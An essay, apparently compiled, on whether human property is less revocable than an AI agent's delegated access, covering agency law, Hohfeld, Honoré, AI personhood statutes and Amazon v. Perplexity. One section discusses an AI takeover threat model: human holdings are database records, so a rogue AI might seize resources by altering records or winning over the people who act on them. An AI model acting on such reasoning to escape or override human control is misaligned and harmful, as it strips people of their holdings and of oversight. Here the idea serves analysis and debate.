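# Whether Human Property Is Any Less Revocable Than an AI System's Delegated Access

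## What it means to own something and what it means to be given access

Property is a set of legal relations between people that determine who may use a thing, keep others away from it and sell it. In most countries these relations now rest on records. A land registry lists the owners of houses, a bank's ledger shows what the bank owes each customer, and brokers keep accounts of who holds which shares. Access is permission to use resources that belong to somebody else. An employee with a company card has access, and so does an AI agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) defines an AI agent as software that perceives the world, can reason and acts autonomously to carry out a user's instructions, for example by planning, booking and paying for a holiday. The banks, registries and courts behind human property can freeze it or reassign it. The common view that humans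 own resources, while AI systems only use what humans let them use and can take back, therefore leaves open whether human property is less revocable than an AI system's delegated access, and by how much.

Suppose a woman owns a house, has $20,000 in a bank account and holds some shares through a broker. She has allowed an AI agent to spend from the account. She, the bank and the company that runs the agent can each stop it from spending without a court's permission. She can cancel its credential (the key or token that identifies it to the bank's computers) or tell it to stop. The bank can block the payments, and the company can switch off the service.

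Her own holdings are harder, though not impossible, to take away. No one can become the owner of her house just by telling her to leave, but a court can order it sold to pay her creditors, and the state can take the land for a road. The bank can stop payments from her account, on its own initiative or on a government's order. She would sell her shares through an entry in her broker's records. If the bank closes her account, she and the agent lose the use of it at the same moment.

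### Title, possession, licence and authority

Title is the legally recognised claim to own a thing, and possession is actual control of it. A person can have one without the other. If a woman lets her house for a year, the tenant has possession and she keeps title. A thief who drives off in her car has possession of it but no title. In common-law countries, a squatter who occupies land for long enough without the owner's permission may gain title to it. A bank balance fits this scheme badly, because there is nothing to possess. The balance is a debt that the bank owes her, and she controls it only insofar as the bank acts on her instructions.

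A licence gives its holder much less than ownership does. According to *Chapter 11 Key facts checklists*, a land law study aid from Oxford University Press, a licence is permission to enter land where entry would otherwise be a trespass. The owner can revoke a bare licence, and it does not bind third parties, so someone who buys the land need not honour it. *Irrevocable Licenses*, a textbook chapter from Open Casebook, explains that a licence is revocable because the user is there by the owner's consent, which the owner can withdraw. The chapter cites a 1986 New York case holding that an ambiguous document creates only a licence revocable at will, not a permanent right. A user therefore needs clear wording to get a lasting right.

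The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that a lease gives a tenant an interest in the property for a set term, which the landlord cannot revoke at will unless the lease expressly allows it. A licensee receives no property interest, even if they sleep in an identical room and pay the same rent.

An agent's authority is like a licence, but it permits acts done in another's name. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a widely used summary of US common law, agency arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives two shopping examples. An instruction to buy two concert tickets at up to $400 each gives express authority. An instruction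 to place the regular grocery order every Sunday also gives implied authority, because the agent has to decide what to do when the usual bread is out of stock.

Under the Restatement, the principal can withdraw this authority "notwithstanding any agreement" with the agent. A principal who has promised never to revoke it can still do so, but may owe damages for breaking the promise. The rule also exists outside the common law. The Louisiana State Legislature's *Art. 3025. Termination by principal*, part of a civil code on the continental European model, allows a principal to end the agent's authority "at any time".

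Both sets of rules have the same exception, which is that permission becomes hard to withdraw when the holder has a stake of its own in the thing. Suppose the woman borrows money and gives the lender a power to sell her shares if she does not repay. The lender holds this power for its own protection, and unless the parties have agreed otherwise, she cannot revoke it while she still owes the money. Louisiana's code allows the parties to make an authority irrevocable when the agent or a third person also has an interest in it. In land law, a licence coupled with an interest, such as a right to take something from another's land, may be irrevocable for as long as the interest lasts.

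It is doubtful that an AI agent is an agent in this legal sense. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems. Desai and Riedl argue that applying it directly would be a mistake, because legal agency rests on mutual assent, whereas people build and run software without asking for its agreement. They regard AI agents as tools. If they are right, the woman in the example acts through the program much as she acts through a cash machine. The program's access is then, if anything, easier to end than a human agent's, because she has made it no promise to break, though she may have a contract with the company that runs it.

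### Claims, powers, liabilities and immunities

The word "right" is too loose for this subject. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) separated the different relations that lawyers had lumped together under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the right of private property as made up of four such relations (privilege, claim, power and immunity).

A claim is a right that someone else do or not do something, and that other party has a matching duty. The woman has a claim against strangers that they stay out of her house, and a claim against the bank that it pay her what it owes. The AI agent has no claims. If the bank wrongly refuses a payment the agent ordered, it wrongs the woman. The agent's position is closer to what Hohfeld called a privilege, the absence of a duty not to do something. The agent breaks no rule by using the account, but nobody owes it a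 duty to let it keep doing so.

A power is the ability to change legal relations by one's own act. The woman has the power to sell her house, and when she uses it, her rights in the house end and the buyer's begin. A human agent who buys tickets in her name also exercises a power, because the purchase leaves her owing the price. If the agent is a program, the power strictly belongs to the woman, who exercises it through the software, but the same amount leaves her account.

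Hohfeld uses "liability" to mean exposure to another person's power, not fault or debt. The woman is under a liability to any human agent who can commit her to a purchase, and to a sheriff who holds a court order to sell her goods. The AI agent's access is the clearest case of liability in the example, because she has the power to revoke it at any time.

Immunity, the opposite of liability, is the position of someone whose rights another person's decision cannot change. A neighbour may move into the woman's house while she is away, but he cannot make himself the owner by declaring that he is. She has an immunity against him and nearly everyone else. She has none against a court with jurisdiction over her debts, except for the possessions that the law exempts from seizure. Because an immunity is always against somebody in particular, whether a holding is revocable depends on who has a power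 over it and on what conditions.

Hohfeld distinguished legal power from the physical ability to do something, and the two differ widely in the case of a bank. A bank has no legal power to cancel its debt to the woman by deleting the entry for her account, so she keeps her immunity even if it deletes the entry. But she cannot pay for anything, including food, until somebody corrects the deletion.

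### Why the comparison matters

The comparison bears on an argument about the danger from advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contend that a superintelligent AI system would take over the world and kill everyone, and often draw analogies to chess, where machines have long beaten the best humans. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee replies that chess is a poor model because both players begin with equal resources, so a small difference in intelligence can decide the game. Outside chess, particular people and organisations already control the essential resources. A rogue AI, Lee writes, would begin with "a massive material disadvantage" relative to governments, large corporations and other institutions unwilling to give up their power.

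Lee supports this with examples from the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained significant political power. Their insights were useful only because governments mobilised vast resources to enrich uranium and intercept messages, and Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman easily kept control of the war effort. Lee adds that Donald Trump owes his political power at least as much to wealth and fame as to raw intelligence.

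One reply is that control of this kind also depends on records and enforcement. Roosevelt's control of the uranium relied on thousands of people who followed orders and honoured contracts because they expected everyone else to keep doing the same. Much modern wealth is even further from anyone's physical control; Simon Lermen, who writes on AI safety, has described property as entries in databases. If that is what the human advantage consists of, an adversary might only need to change the records, or win over the people and machines that act on them, rather than seize the factories one by one.

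In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power-to from power-over. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and people typically get it through money, land, natural resources and factories. Power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. Bales argues that illegitimate power over someone always disempowers that person, while a person can gain power-to without disempowering anyone else. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and leave everybody else healthier. But some resources are scarce, and whoever acquires them may deprive others.

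The woman's house gives her power-to, in that she can live in it, lend it or borrow against it. But a good part of this depends on officials' power over other people, since she can keep a determined intruder out only because the police will remove him. If the police stopped answering her calls, she would lose much of what the house is worth to her, even though she would still be its registered owner.

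This reply does not refute Lee. People run the registries, banks and police today, and an AI system that wanted their resources would have to get past them. An AI system also doesn't automatically benefit when human control weakens, because an owner can lose control of a factory without any AI system gaining it. But Lee's argument reads most naturally as a point about resources humans already have, and much of what they have is theirs only while other people honour their claims to it. The size of the human advantage therefore depends on how easily humans can lose those holdings.

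### The parts of revocability

Revocation here means any act that ends a holder's control of a resource, from cancelling a credential to confiscating land. Revocability is how easily this can happen, and a holding can be secure in some respects but not in others.

The safety of a holding depends first on who can revoke it, since a holding that fifty parties can end is less safe than one that only a single court can end, other things being equal. It also depends on what the revoker would lose. Someone who cancels a token loses almost nothing. *Pricing expropriation risk in natural resource contracts* lists three possible losses for a state that seizes an oil field: the state company may produce oil less efficiently than the private firm did, the government may have to pay compensation, and other investors may lose confidence, which hurts the whole economy. A holder who can increase such losses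 is safer, even if the state's legal power stays the same.

Removing someone from a property often costs more when it takes longer. According to the legal-training company BARBRI (2024), an owner can remove a licensee at any time and for any reason by peaceable "self-help", which means without going to court, but may face months or years of litigation to remove a tenant. The physical act is much the same in both cases, and almost all of the delay comes from procedure.

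The agent's speed matters too, because a principal who can revoke access in a minute has little protection against an agent that does its damage in a second. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement, two conventional remedies for untrustworthy agents, might not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions and operate at unprecedented speed and scale.

Advance notice protects the holder by leaving time to object or to move the asset elsewhere. The revoker must also give notice before the revocation works. Under the Restatement, a principal's revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. Even then, the agent may keep apparent authority, which lasts as long as a third party can reasonably believe that the agent still acts for the principal. A shopkeeper who has dealt with the same buying agent for years, and has not heard of the agent's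 dismissal, may still be able to hold the principal to a sale.

Regulation E is the US federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an access device as a card, code or other means of starting a transfer. If a consumer gives such a device to someone with authority to make transfers, and that person exceeds the authority, the consumer is fully liable until she notifies the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, applies this rule to AI agents that pay with a consumer's credentials. The rule doesn't fit perfectly, because a "person" in the regulation is a human being or an organisation, and a program is neither. A court would have to look to the company behind the agent or reason by analogy. If Goodwin is right,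 though, a consumer who tells her agent to stop but doesn't notify her bank is still liable for the transfers it makes.

Remedy is what the holder can get afterwards: a hearing, compensation or the thing itself. The owner of land taken for a road can usually demand payment, but an AI agent has no remedy if the woman cancels its credential. Revocations also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A freeze is an order that stops an owner from using an asset without transferring title, and it can end with the asset intact. Expropriation, in which a state takes title, is harder to undo, particularly once the state has sold the asset to somebody else. The woman can restore her agent's access in a minute, but she may be unable to recover a payment the agent has already made.

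Lastly, holdings differ in whether many of them can be ended at once. A state that wants a thousand houses must usually deal with a thousand owners, who can hire lawyers and vote. An AI company could end the access of every agent on its systems with a single decision. Some human holdings are less separate than houses, though. A thousand balances at one bank are recorded in the same ledger, so they could also end together.

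### What a revocable holding is worth

A simple formula brings some of these parts together. Let an asset yield y a year, and let r be the discount rate, the return that the holder could earn elsewhere. Let h be the yearly chance of revocation, and c the share of the asset's value that the holder gets back as compensation. The value of the holding is then

V = y / (r + h(1 − c)).

Someone who keeps an asset worth V gives up the interest she could earn on V, which is rV a year at interest rate r. Each year she also has a chance h of losing the asset and recovering only cV, so her expected loss is h(1 − c)V a year. The asset is worth exactly V to her when its annual yield y equals the sum of these two amounts, y = rV + h(1 − c)V. Solving for V gives V = y / (r + h(1 − c)), so the risk of an uncompensated loss has the same effect on value as adding h(1 − c) to the interest rate.

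With a yield of 100 a year and a discount rate of 5 per cent, the values are these:

| Yearly chance of revocation | Share compensated | Value of the holding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none needed | 2,000 |
| 1% | 0 | 1,667 |
| 10% | 0 | 667 |
| 10% | 80% | 1,429 |
| 50% | 0 | 182 |

A 1 per cent annual risk of losing a holding, which many owners would hardly notice, removes a sixth of its value. At 50 per cent, the holder can expect only about two years' yield. Compensation makes a large difference. A 10 per cent risk with 80 per cent of the value repaid is equivalent to a 2 per cent risk with nothing repaid. So a holding that its owner is fairly likely to lose can be worth more than one she is unlikely to lose, if only the first loss would be compensated.

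The economist David Friedman uses oil to show why people use things up when their hold on them is insecure. In a passage reproduced in Bet On It's *Friedman Extends Hotelling*, an owner of underground oil believes there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone else will seize it. At 5 per cent interest, the owner will leave the oil in the ground only if its price is expected to rise by over 15 per cent a year, enough to cover both the lost interest and the risk of seizure. Otherwise, it makes sense to pump the oil now.

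The example also shows a weakness in the formula, which treats h as fixed. In the model of *Resource management under endogenous risk of expropriation*, the risk rises with the value of the resource in the ground and falls with the cost of taking it. *Pricing expropriation risk in natural resource contracts* models the government as holding an option to seize an oil field whenever it chooses, and finds that this option can be worth a substantial amount under realistic market conditions. A government with such an option will tend to use it when the field is most valuable, so using an average h understates the owner's expected loss and makes V too high. The formula also leaves out temporary freezes, compensation that arrives ten years late, and the chance that the woman loses her house, savings and shares in the same month.

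Its most serious omission is power that is useful even when held briefly. The formula counts a steady yield, so it gives almost no weight to a holding that lasts a day. Yet a shareholder's proxy valid for a single meeting can help elect a board that runs the company for a year. The woman's $20,000 earns less than three dollars a day at 5 per cent interest, but an agent with one day's access to the account can spend all of it.

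## The case that ownership and delegated access differ in kind

A lawyer would argue that ending a person's title is a different act from ending an agent's access. Comparing the two only by cost, speed, notice and remedy, which all vary by degree, makes title look like access that is hard to end. A woman who cancels her AI agent's credential is exercising a right over her own money and needs no reason. Anyone who takes the money from her needs a legal ground, such as an unpaid debt or a tax, and wrongs her if there is none.

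### What an owner has that a delegate lacks

The best-known analysis of ownership in English-language legal philosophy is "Ownership" (1961), an essay by the Oxford jurist Tony Honoré. It lists eleven "incidents", the features that mature legal systems normally attach to full ownership. An owner may possess the thing, use it, manage it, take the income from it, and sell, consume or destroy it. She has security in it, can leave it to her heirs, and holds it for no fixed term. She must not use it to harm others, and her creditors can have it seized. The last incident is ownership's residuary character, which means that when a lesser interest ends, such as a tenant's lease, the rights return to the owner.

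Security, which Honoré described as in effect an immunity from expropriation, matters most here. Apart from bankruptcy and seizure for debt, title passes only with the owner's consent, so an owner who stays solvent can expect to keep the thing for as long as she likes. Honoré accepted that a state may have power to take particular things, and thought it important that the state pay for them. But Honoré thought a general power to take anything from anyone would be fatal to ownership as we know it, even if the taker always paid. The valuation formula V = y / (r + h(1 − c)) doesn't account for this objection. When compensation is complete (c = 1), the risk term is zero, so a house that a stranger may buy against its owner's will has the same value as one that nobody can take.

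A delegate has very little of what is on Honoré's list. The American Law Institute's Restatement forbids an agent to use the principal's property for its own purposes, or for a third party's, unless the principal consents. An agent may handle a fortune and have no right to a cent of it beyond its pay. The agent's authority is also fragile in ways that title is not:

| Event | Effect on the owner's title | Effect on the agent's actual authority |
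|---|---|---|
| The owner says that the agent must stop | None | Ends when the agent has notice |
| The owner dies | Passes to heirs | Ends when the agent has notice |
| The owner permanently loses mental capacity | None | Ends when the agent has notice, unless a written instrument provides otherwise |
| The agent dies | None | Ends |
| The owner would clearly no longer agree | None | Ends when the agent should reasonably see this |

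In each of these cases, the owner does not have to show cause, hold a hearing or compensate the agent for what it has lost, unless she made a separate promise. The agent can renounce its authority just as freely by telling the owner.

Another difference is that the woman's title to her house binds strangers who have never heard of her, while a delegate's permission is mainly a matter between the delegate and the principal.

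Her bank balance is a harder case because it is a claim against the bank alone. But that claim outlasts her access to the account, since a bank that closes her account must still pay her what it owes. When she ends the agent's access, the agent has no remaining claim.

### The holder is also somebody's property

So far the argument would apply equally to a human agent, such as a house-sitter or a company's buyer, but an AI system is in a weaker position. A buyer who loses the company card still has a home, savings and a reputation, and can sue for unpaid wages. An AI system runs on hardware and files that someone owns, and the owner may switch it off, retrain it or delete it. The owner can therefore eliminate the system as well as its access, at least for the copies under its control. The law treats killing a human owner as murder, and the victim's property still passes to the heirs.

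An AI system also cannot complain to a court. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that under current US law, AI systems are not legal persons with rights and duties of their own, though it is unsettled whether they are products, services or something else. American courts have ruled on similar questions. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a case about photographs that a macaque took of itself, the federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that an animal can sue under a federal statute only if Congress has plainly provided for it. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that a computer scientist could not register a copyright in a picture with an AI system as its sole author. The court reasoned in part that copyright belongs at first to the author, so Congress must have had in mind authors who can own property.

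### State laws against AI personhood

Four states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. AI Frontiers listed them in September 2026 as Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, out of twelve states where legislators had introduced such bills since 2022. Idaho's law came first and was aimed mainly at claims on behalf of nature and animals. According to Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The law exempts towns, corporations and other legal entities that Idaho recognised before July 2022. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

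In April 2026, Tennessee excluded artificial intelligence from the definition of "person" in its code, along with "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine", according to the summary of the enacted law in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). The original bill defined a natural person as a living member of the species *Homo sapiens*, but the state senate replaced that text with a shorter version (LegiList, *SB 837*, 2025).

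None of the four laws expressly bans AI ownership. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would do so, and would also bar AI systems from marriage and corporate office, but none had become law by September 2026. The long title of the Ohio bill, Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, states the aim of declaring AI systems "nonsentient" and keeping them from legal personhood. An express ban on ownership would add little in practice in the four states, since only a legal person can hold title.

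The four laws changed little when they took effect, for the same reason. According to AI Frontiers, they matter mainly for the future, because American judges can develop the common law and might otherwise have recognised an AI system as a person. Some sponsors had larger aims. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the Idaho sponsor, Tammy Nichols: "[w]e don’t want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences."

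A legislature can repeal any such law whenever it has the votes, so Tony Rost, who directs The Harder Problem, overstates when he writes in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that every one of them closes the question permanently. His reason is that none has an expiry date or requires legislators to review the science. Few legislatures would be eager to repeal, though, and Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026. Courts may also intervene. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026.

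### Amazon v. Perplexity

Most disputes about an AI agent's access will concern which humans or companies may end it. The leading case is between the retailer Amazon and Perplexity, an AI start-up. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first in which a federal appeals court applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to AI agents. The Act, the main US law against hacking, lets a company sue someone who intentionally accesses its computers without authorisation, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

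In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user wants something from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow the company's AI products on its site, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity still chose not to identify the Assistant in the "user-agent string", the text a browser uses to describe itself to websites. Amazon could have used that text to recognise the Assistant and block it.

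Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Act and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, that barred the Assistant from Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts "with the Amazon user’s permission but without authorization by Amazon". Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a law firm's note from that month, concluded that an agent's access may be illegal once a website prohibits it, even if the user has agreed. On this reading, the agent needed permission from both the user and Amazon, and either could withdraw it. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold shortly before it was due to take effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping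 Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

On 4 August three judges of the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. Judge Milan Smith (2026), writing for all three, noted that the Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and that "whoever" covers people and companies. However advanced the Assistant may be, he wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore had to decide whether Perplexity or the shopper had used that tool to gain access. Access in this statute means entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entry. The court concluded that the shopper gains access, with the Assistant's help.

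Two other considerations supported the same conclusion. The Act is primarily a criminal statute, so courts resolve real doubts about its meaning against liability. And if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, millions of ordinary shoppers might be its accomplices, which Smith thought Congress was unlikely to have intended. Amazon had relied on a 2016 decision in which the Ninth Circuit held the firm Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith answered that the earlier court had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether the access was authorised.

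Amazon's petition for a rehearing before eleven judges contains the best objection to the ruling. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon pointed out that a user may say only "order paper towels". Perplexity's software then picks Amazon, presents the user's stored credentials and clicks through the secured pages. The user never decided to visit Amazon, so it is a stretch to say that the user accessed it. The court refused to reconsider on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The objection may well return, because Smith expressly left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains entry. A second Cooley note, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, warns that agents that do not go through the user's own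 computer face greater legal risk.

The ruling made the Assistant's access harder for Amazon to block, because Amazon can no longer count on anti-hacking law to keep out an agent built this way. But the opinion does not require Amazon to serve the Assistant or to stop trying to detect it. The court confirmed in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users, and it did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. The hacking claims also remain to be tried, since the appeal concerned a preliminary order.

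The Assistant gained no rights of its own. Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about which human or company was acting through the software, and neither argued that the software was acting for itself. The ruling protects the Assistant's access only because the court regarded that access as the shopper's. The shopper can still switch the Assistant off, Perplexity can withdraw the service, and if Amazon lawfully closes the shopper's account, the Assistant loses access too. A ruling that the Assistant was a person would have been worse for Perplexity's product, because the Act punishes a person who enters a computer without authorisation.

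The phrase "a tool, not a person" applies only to the meaning of one word in one statute, and Smith added that the legal understanding of AI agents will doubtless change as they grow more sophisticated. But the phrase is consistent with Desai and Riedl's view that AI agents are tools in law generally.

### Delegation rights

If the shopper is the one who gains access, the law could go further and give her a right to send software in her place. In *Delegation Rights*, the economists Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should control that choice, and define a delegation right as an account holder's right to authorise an automated proxy to use privileges she already has. The right has four limits. The user can revoke it. The proxy acts under her identity and not as a new account holder. The proxy can do only what she could do herself. The right covers only how she uses the account, so it gives nobody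 a claim to the platform's data or servers.

Zhang and Xu compare three regimes. Under Platform Control, a company such as Amazon may exclude automated proxies as it pleases. Under User Control, the account holder has a protected right to use them. Under Certified Delegation, the platform must admit proxies that meet verifiable standards but may exclude any that do not. These standards include explicit authorisation, limits on how often a proxy contacts the site, and auditable records.

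Zhang and Xu object that Platform Control allows what economists call hold-up. Once a user and an agent's maker have spent money on making the agent work well with one platform, the platform can demand a share of the gain by threatening to shut the agent out. They model the bargaining with the Shapley value, which gives each party a share equal to the average value it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join the deal.

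Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user, an agent's maker and a platform can together create 90 of value. If the platform has a veto, nothing works until all three agree, and each gets 30. If the user and the maker spend 12 between them on an improvement that adds 15 to the total, they get only two thirds of the 15, or 10. So they don't make the improvement, even though it would add more than it costs.

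Now suppose the user has a protected right, and she and the maker can create 60 without the platform's agreement. The platform adds value only if it joins last. That happens in two of the six possible orders, and it adds 30 each time, so its average contribution is 10. This leaves 80 for the user and the maker. If the same improvement adds 15 whether or not the platform cooperates, the user and the maker keep all of it, and the investment pays.

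User Control has a different fault. The agent's maker spends too little on preventing fraud, overloaded servers and leaked messages because it does not bear their whole cost. The danger varies with the platform. A shopping agent mostly handles its own user's affairs, while an agent inside a messaging account also reads messages from people who never agreed to it. Certified Delegation is a compromise between the two extremes. In Zhang and Xu's simulations, less value is lost under it than under either extreme, but they call the simulations illustrative and do not offer them as estimates for any real dispute. The results show that certification can help under the chosen parameters, but they do not show that it would help at Amazon.

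The definition requires that the user be able to revoke access because, without this, delegation "begins to resemble account transfer". An agent that could keep using the woman's account after she told it to stop would be, for practical purposes, a second account holder whom neither she nor the platform had accepted. The scheme therefore protects the agent's access against the platform but not against the user. The right belongs to her, and she would be the one to complain if the platform violated it. The model's three players are the user, the platform and the company that provides the agent. The agent itself is not a player and receives no share of the surplus.

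This fits the case for a difference in kind, since even a proposal designed to make delegated access more secure does so by giving a human another right. But it is weak evidence that ownership and delegated access must differ in this way. Zhang and Xu included revocability in their definition, so their model could not have shown an agent doing better with access that the user cannot end.

### Powers, trusts and companies

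Some holders are legally secure without being human owners, and they are a harder problem for the argument. One is a lender with a power to sell the borrower's shares. The borrower normally cannot revoke this power while she owes the money. Under the Restatement, it also survives her loss of capacity, and it survives her death if the debt it secures outlives her. It ends early only if the lender gives it up or if using it becomes illegal or impossible.

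Defenders of a difference in kind can reasonably reply that the lender is secure because it has something close to a property right in the shares. The Restatement treats the lender's power as distinct from an agent's authority, and California Civil Code's *Termination Of Agency* exempts from revocation only a power "coupled with an interest in the subject of the agency". An AI agent with no legally recognised interests cannot qualify for that exemption.

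The durable power of attorney is a stronger counterexample. A woman who expects to develop dementia can sign a document that keeps her son's authority over her account in force after she loses capacity. He has no stake in the money and holds the power entirely for her benefit, yet once she is incapable she cannot revoke it, and she may remain in that position for years. A court can still remove him, and his authority ends when she dies. Revocation at will is therefore the normal rule for delegates but not part of what delegation means.

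Trusts separate security from ownership. In a trust, one person (the trustee) holds title to assets and must use them for somebody else (the beneficiary). The founder of an irrevocable trust cannot take the assets back. The trustee may not spend them for personal purposes, and a court can replace a trustee who does. The beneficiary has no title in the ordinary sense, but can enforce the trust against the trustee and can often recover assets from an outsider who knew that the trustee was selling them improperly. Some trusts also protect the assets from the beneficiary's creditors, which makes the beneficiary safer than an outright owner would be. Many American states allow a trust for the care of a pet. The pet owns nothing and cannot sue, but someone appointed by the founder or a court can compel the trustee to pay for its food.

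Companies pose the biggest problem for the argument about the holder. A company is an artificial person that owns land and money in its own name, but it is also, in a loose sense, owned. Its shareholders can vote to dissolve it, which ends the holder and its holdings together. So being owned cannot be what stops an AI system from owning things. Companies can own things because legislators and judges found this useful. As the law professor Michael Froomkin told SAN in *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, it is "convenient to treat a corporation as a person" for purposes such as making contracts and owning property. Idaho's legislators evidently saw the problem, since they had to exempt corporations from their ban.

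Dissolving a company still differs from deleting a program. Shareholders must follow a legal procedure and pay the company's creditors before dividing what is left, whereas a program has no debts for its owner to settle before deleting it. But these requirements also come from statutes, and they protect creditors and shareholders more than the company. They do not mark a natural boundary between things that can own property and things that cannot.

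These cases leave the distinction between title and permission intact, but they undermine the idea that it divides humans from machines. A human house-sitter has only permission, as an AI agent does, and a company can hold title, as a human can. Legal rules determine who can hold title, and legislators have changed those rules for whole classes of people. Under English common law, a woman's money and movable goods became her husband's when she married, and the Married Women's Property Act of 1882 let wives hold property as their own. Parliament changed who could hold title, though neither women nor the meaning of title had changed. A legislature could do the same for AI systems, as proposals to give them property rights assume, whether or not it would be wise.

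An owner's immunity is also a product of law, but in the United States it is harder to change than Tennessee's exclusion of machines from its definition of "person." The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Changing that requires a constitutional amendment, whereas Tennessee could readmit machines to its definition with an ordinary bill.

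## The case that they differ only in degree

The Fifth Amendment protects the woman's house only while judges apply it and officials obey their orders. Several lawyers and philosophers have concluded from facts like this that an owner's control over a thing consists of what other people will do, or refrain from doing, for the owner's benefit. If they are right, ownership and delegated access both last only as long as other people go along with them, and ownership is merely harder to revoke. The argument is much older than computers, and Lermen and Yudkowsky have applied versions of it to AI.

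### From Bentham to Murphy and Nagel

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) denied that there is any natural property, arguing that property and law "are born together, and die together". In *Principles of the Civil Code* he called property "nothing but a basis of expectation", meaning the owner's expectation of drawing certain advantages from a thing. Physical possession does not establish ownership, since a man in London may own cloth in the Indies but not the coat he is wearing. Without law, a hunter can hope to keep a deer only while his cave stays undiscovered and he is on guard and stronger than his rivals. Bentham held that law makes this weak expectation strong.

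Bentham used the word "law" broadly enough to cover even the slightest agreement among hunters to respect one another's catch. His slogan therefore makes property depend on other people's cooperation, but not necessarily on a state. Later in the same work, he conceded that "a feeble kind of property" existed before the laws, and that the first legislators had to work around it.

In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale (1923) disputed the economist Thomas Nixon Carver's view that a government protecting property merely stops non-owners from using force against owners. Hale replied that a non-owner may not handle the property even peacefully. The government makes everyone but the owner keep off, and the owner can lift that duty for a price. A customer pays five cents for a bag of peanuts because the law forbids him to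 eat them without paying. By the same reasoning, a man with no property has to work for some owner, because the law forbids him to eat any of the food that exists or to farm any of the land that could grow more.

Hale thought some coercion was unavoidable under any system, and he wanted a sense of the word that carried no moral judgment. In *Are Markets Coercive?*, the newsletter writer bleedingheartlibertarian observes that progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives both now quote Hale to indict capitalism.

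The philosopher Morris Cohen similarly argued in *Property and Sovereignty* (1927) that a property right is a relation between the owner and other people in reference to things, and that its essence is the right to exclude those people. When other people need the thing, the right to exclude them becomes a power to make them do what the owner wants. Cohen therefore wrote that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings", *imperium* being the Roman term for a ruler's power over people. When a court lets a gas company earn 6 per cent on its investment, it protects what the company has and also assigns it a share of goods that nobody has made yet. A later court could reduce the company's wealth by allowing only 3 per cent, even though its physical property would be unchanged.

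Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel applied this line of thought to taxation in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). Without taxes there would be no government, and without government there would be no money, banks, companies or stock exchanges. They infer that people can be entitled only to what a legitimate system leaves them after tax, not to all of their pre-tax income, so it is a mistake to complain that taxation takes what was already theirs.

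The philosopher Wendt, in *Taxation and the Moral Authority of Conventions*, separates two claims in this argument. The first is that legal ownership depends on legal conventions, which is trivially true because what a person legally owns is what she owns after tax. The second, which is the interesting one, is that such conventions, once in place, also determine at least part of what she is morally entitled to. The first claim is the one that matters for revocability, because the woman can lose her house through a change in the law or in its enforcement, whatever she is morally entitled to.

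### The argument in steps

Put together, these writers supply most of the following argument:

1. To own a thing is to have rights against other people concerning it, above all the right to keep them away from it.
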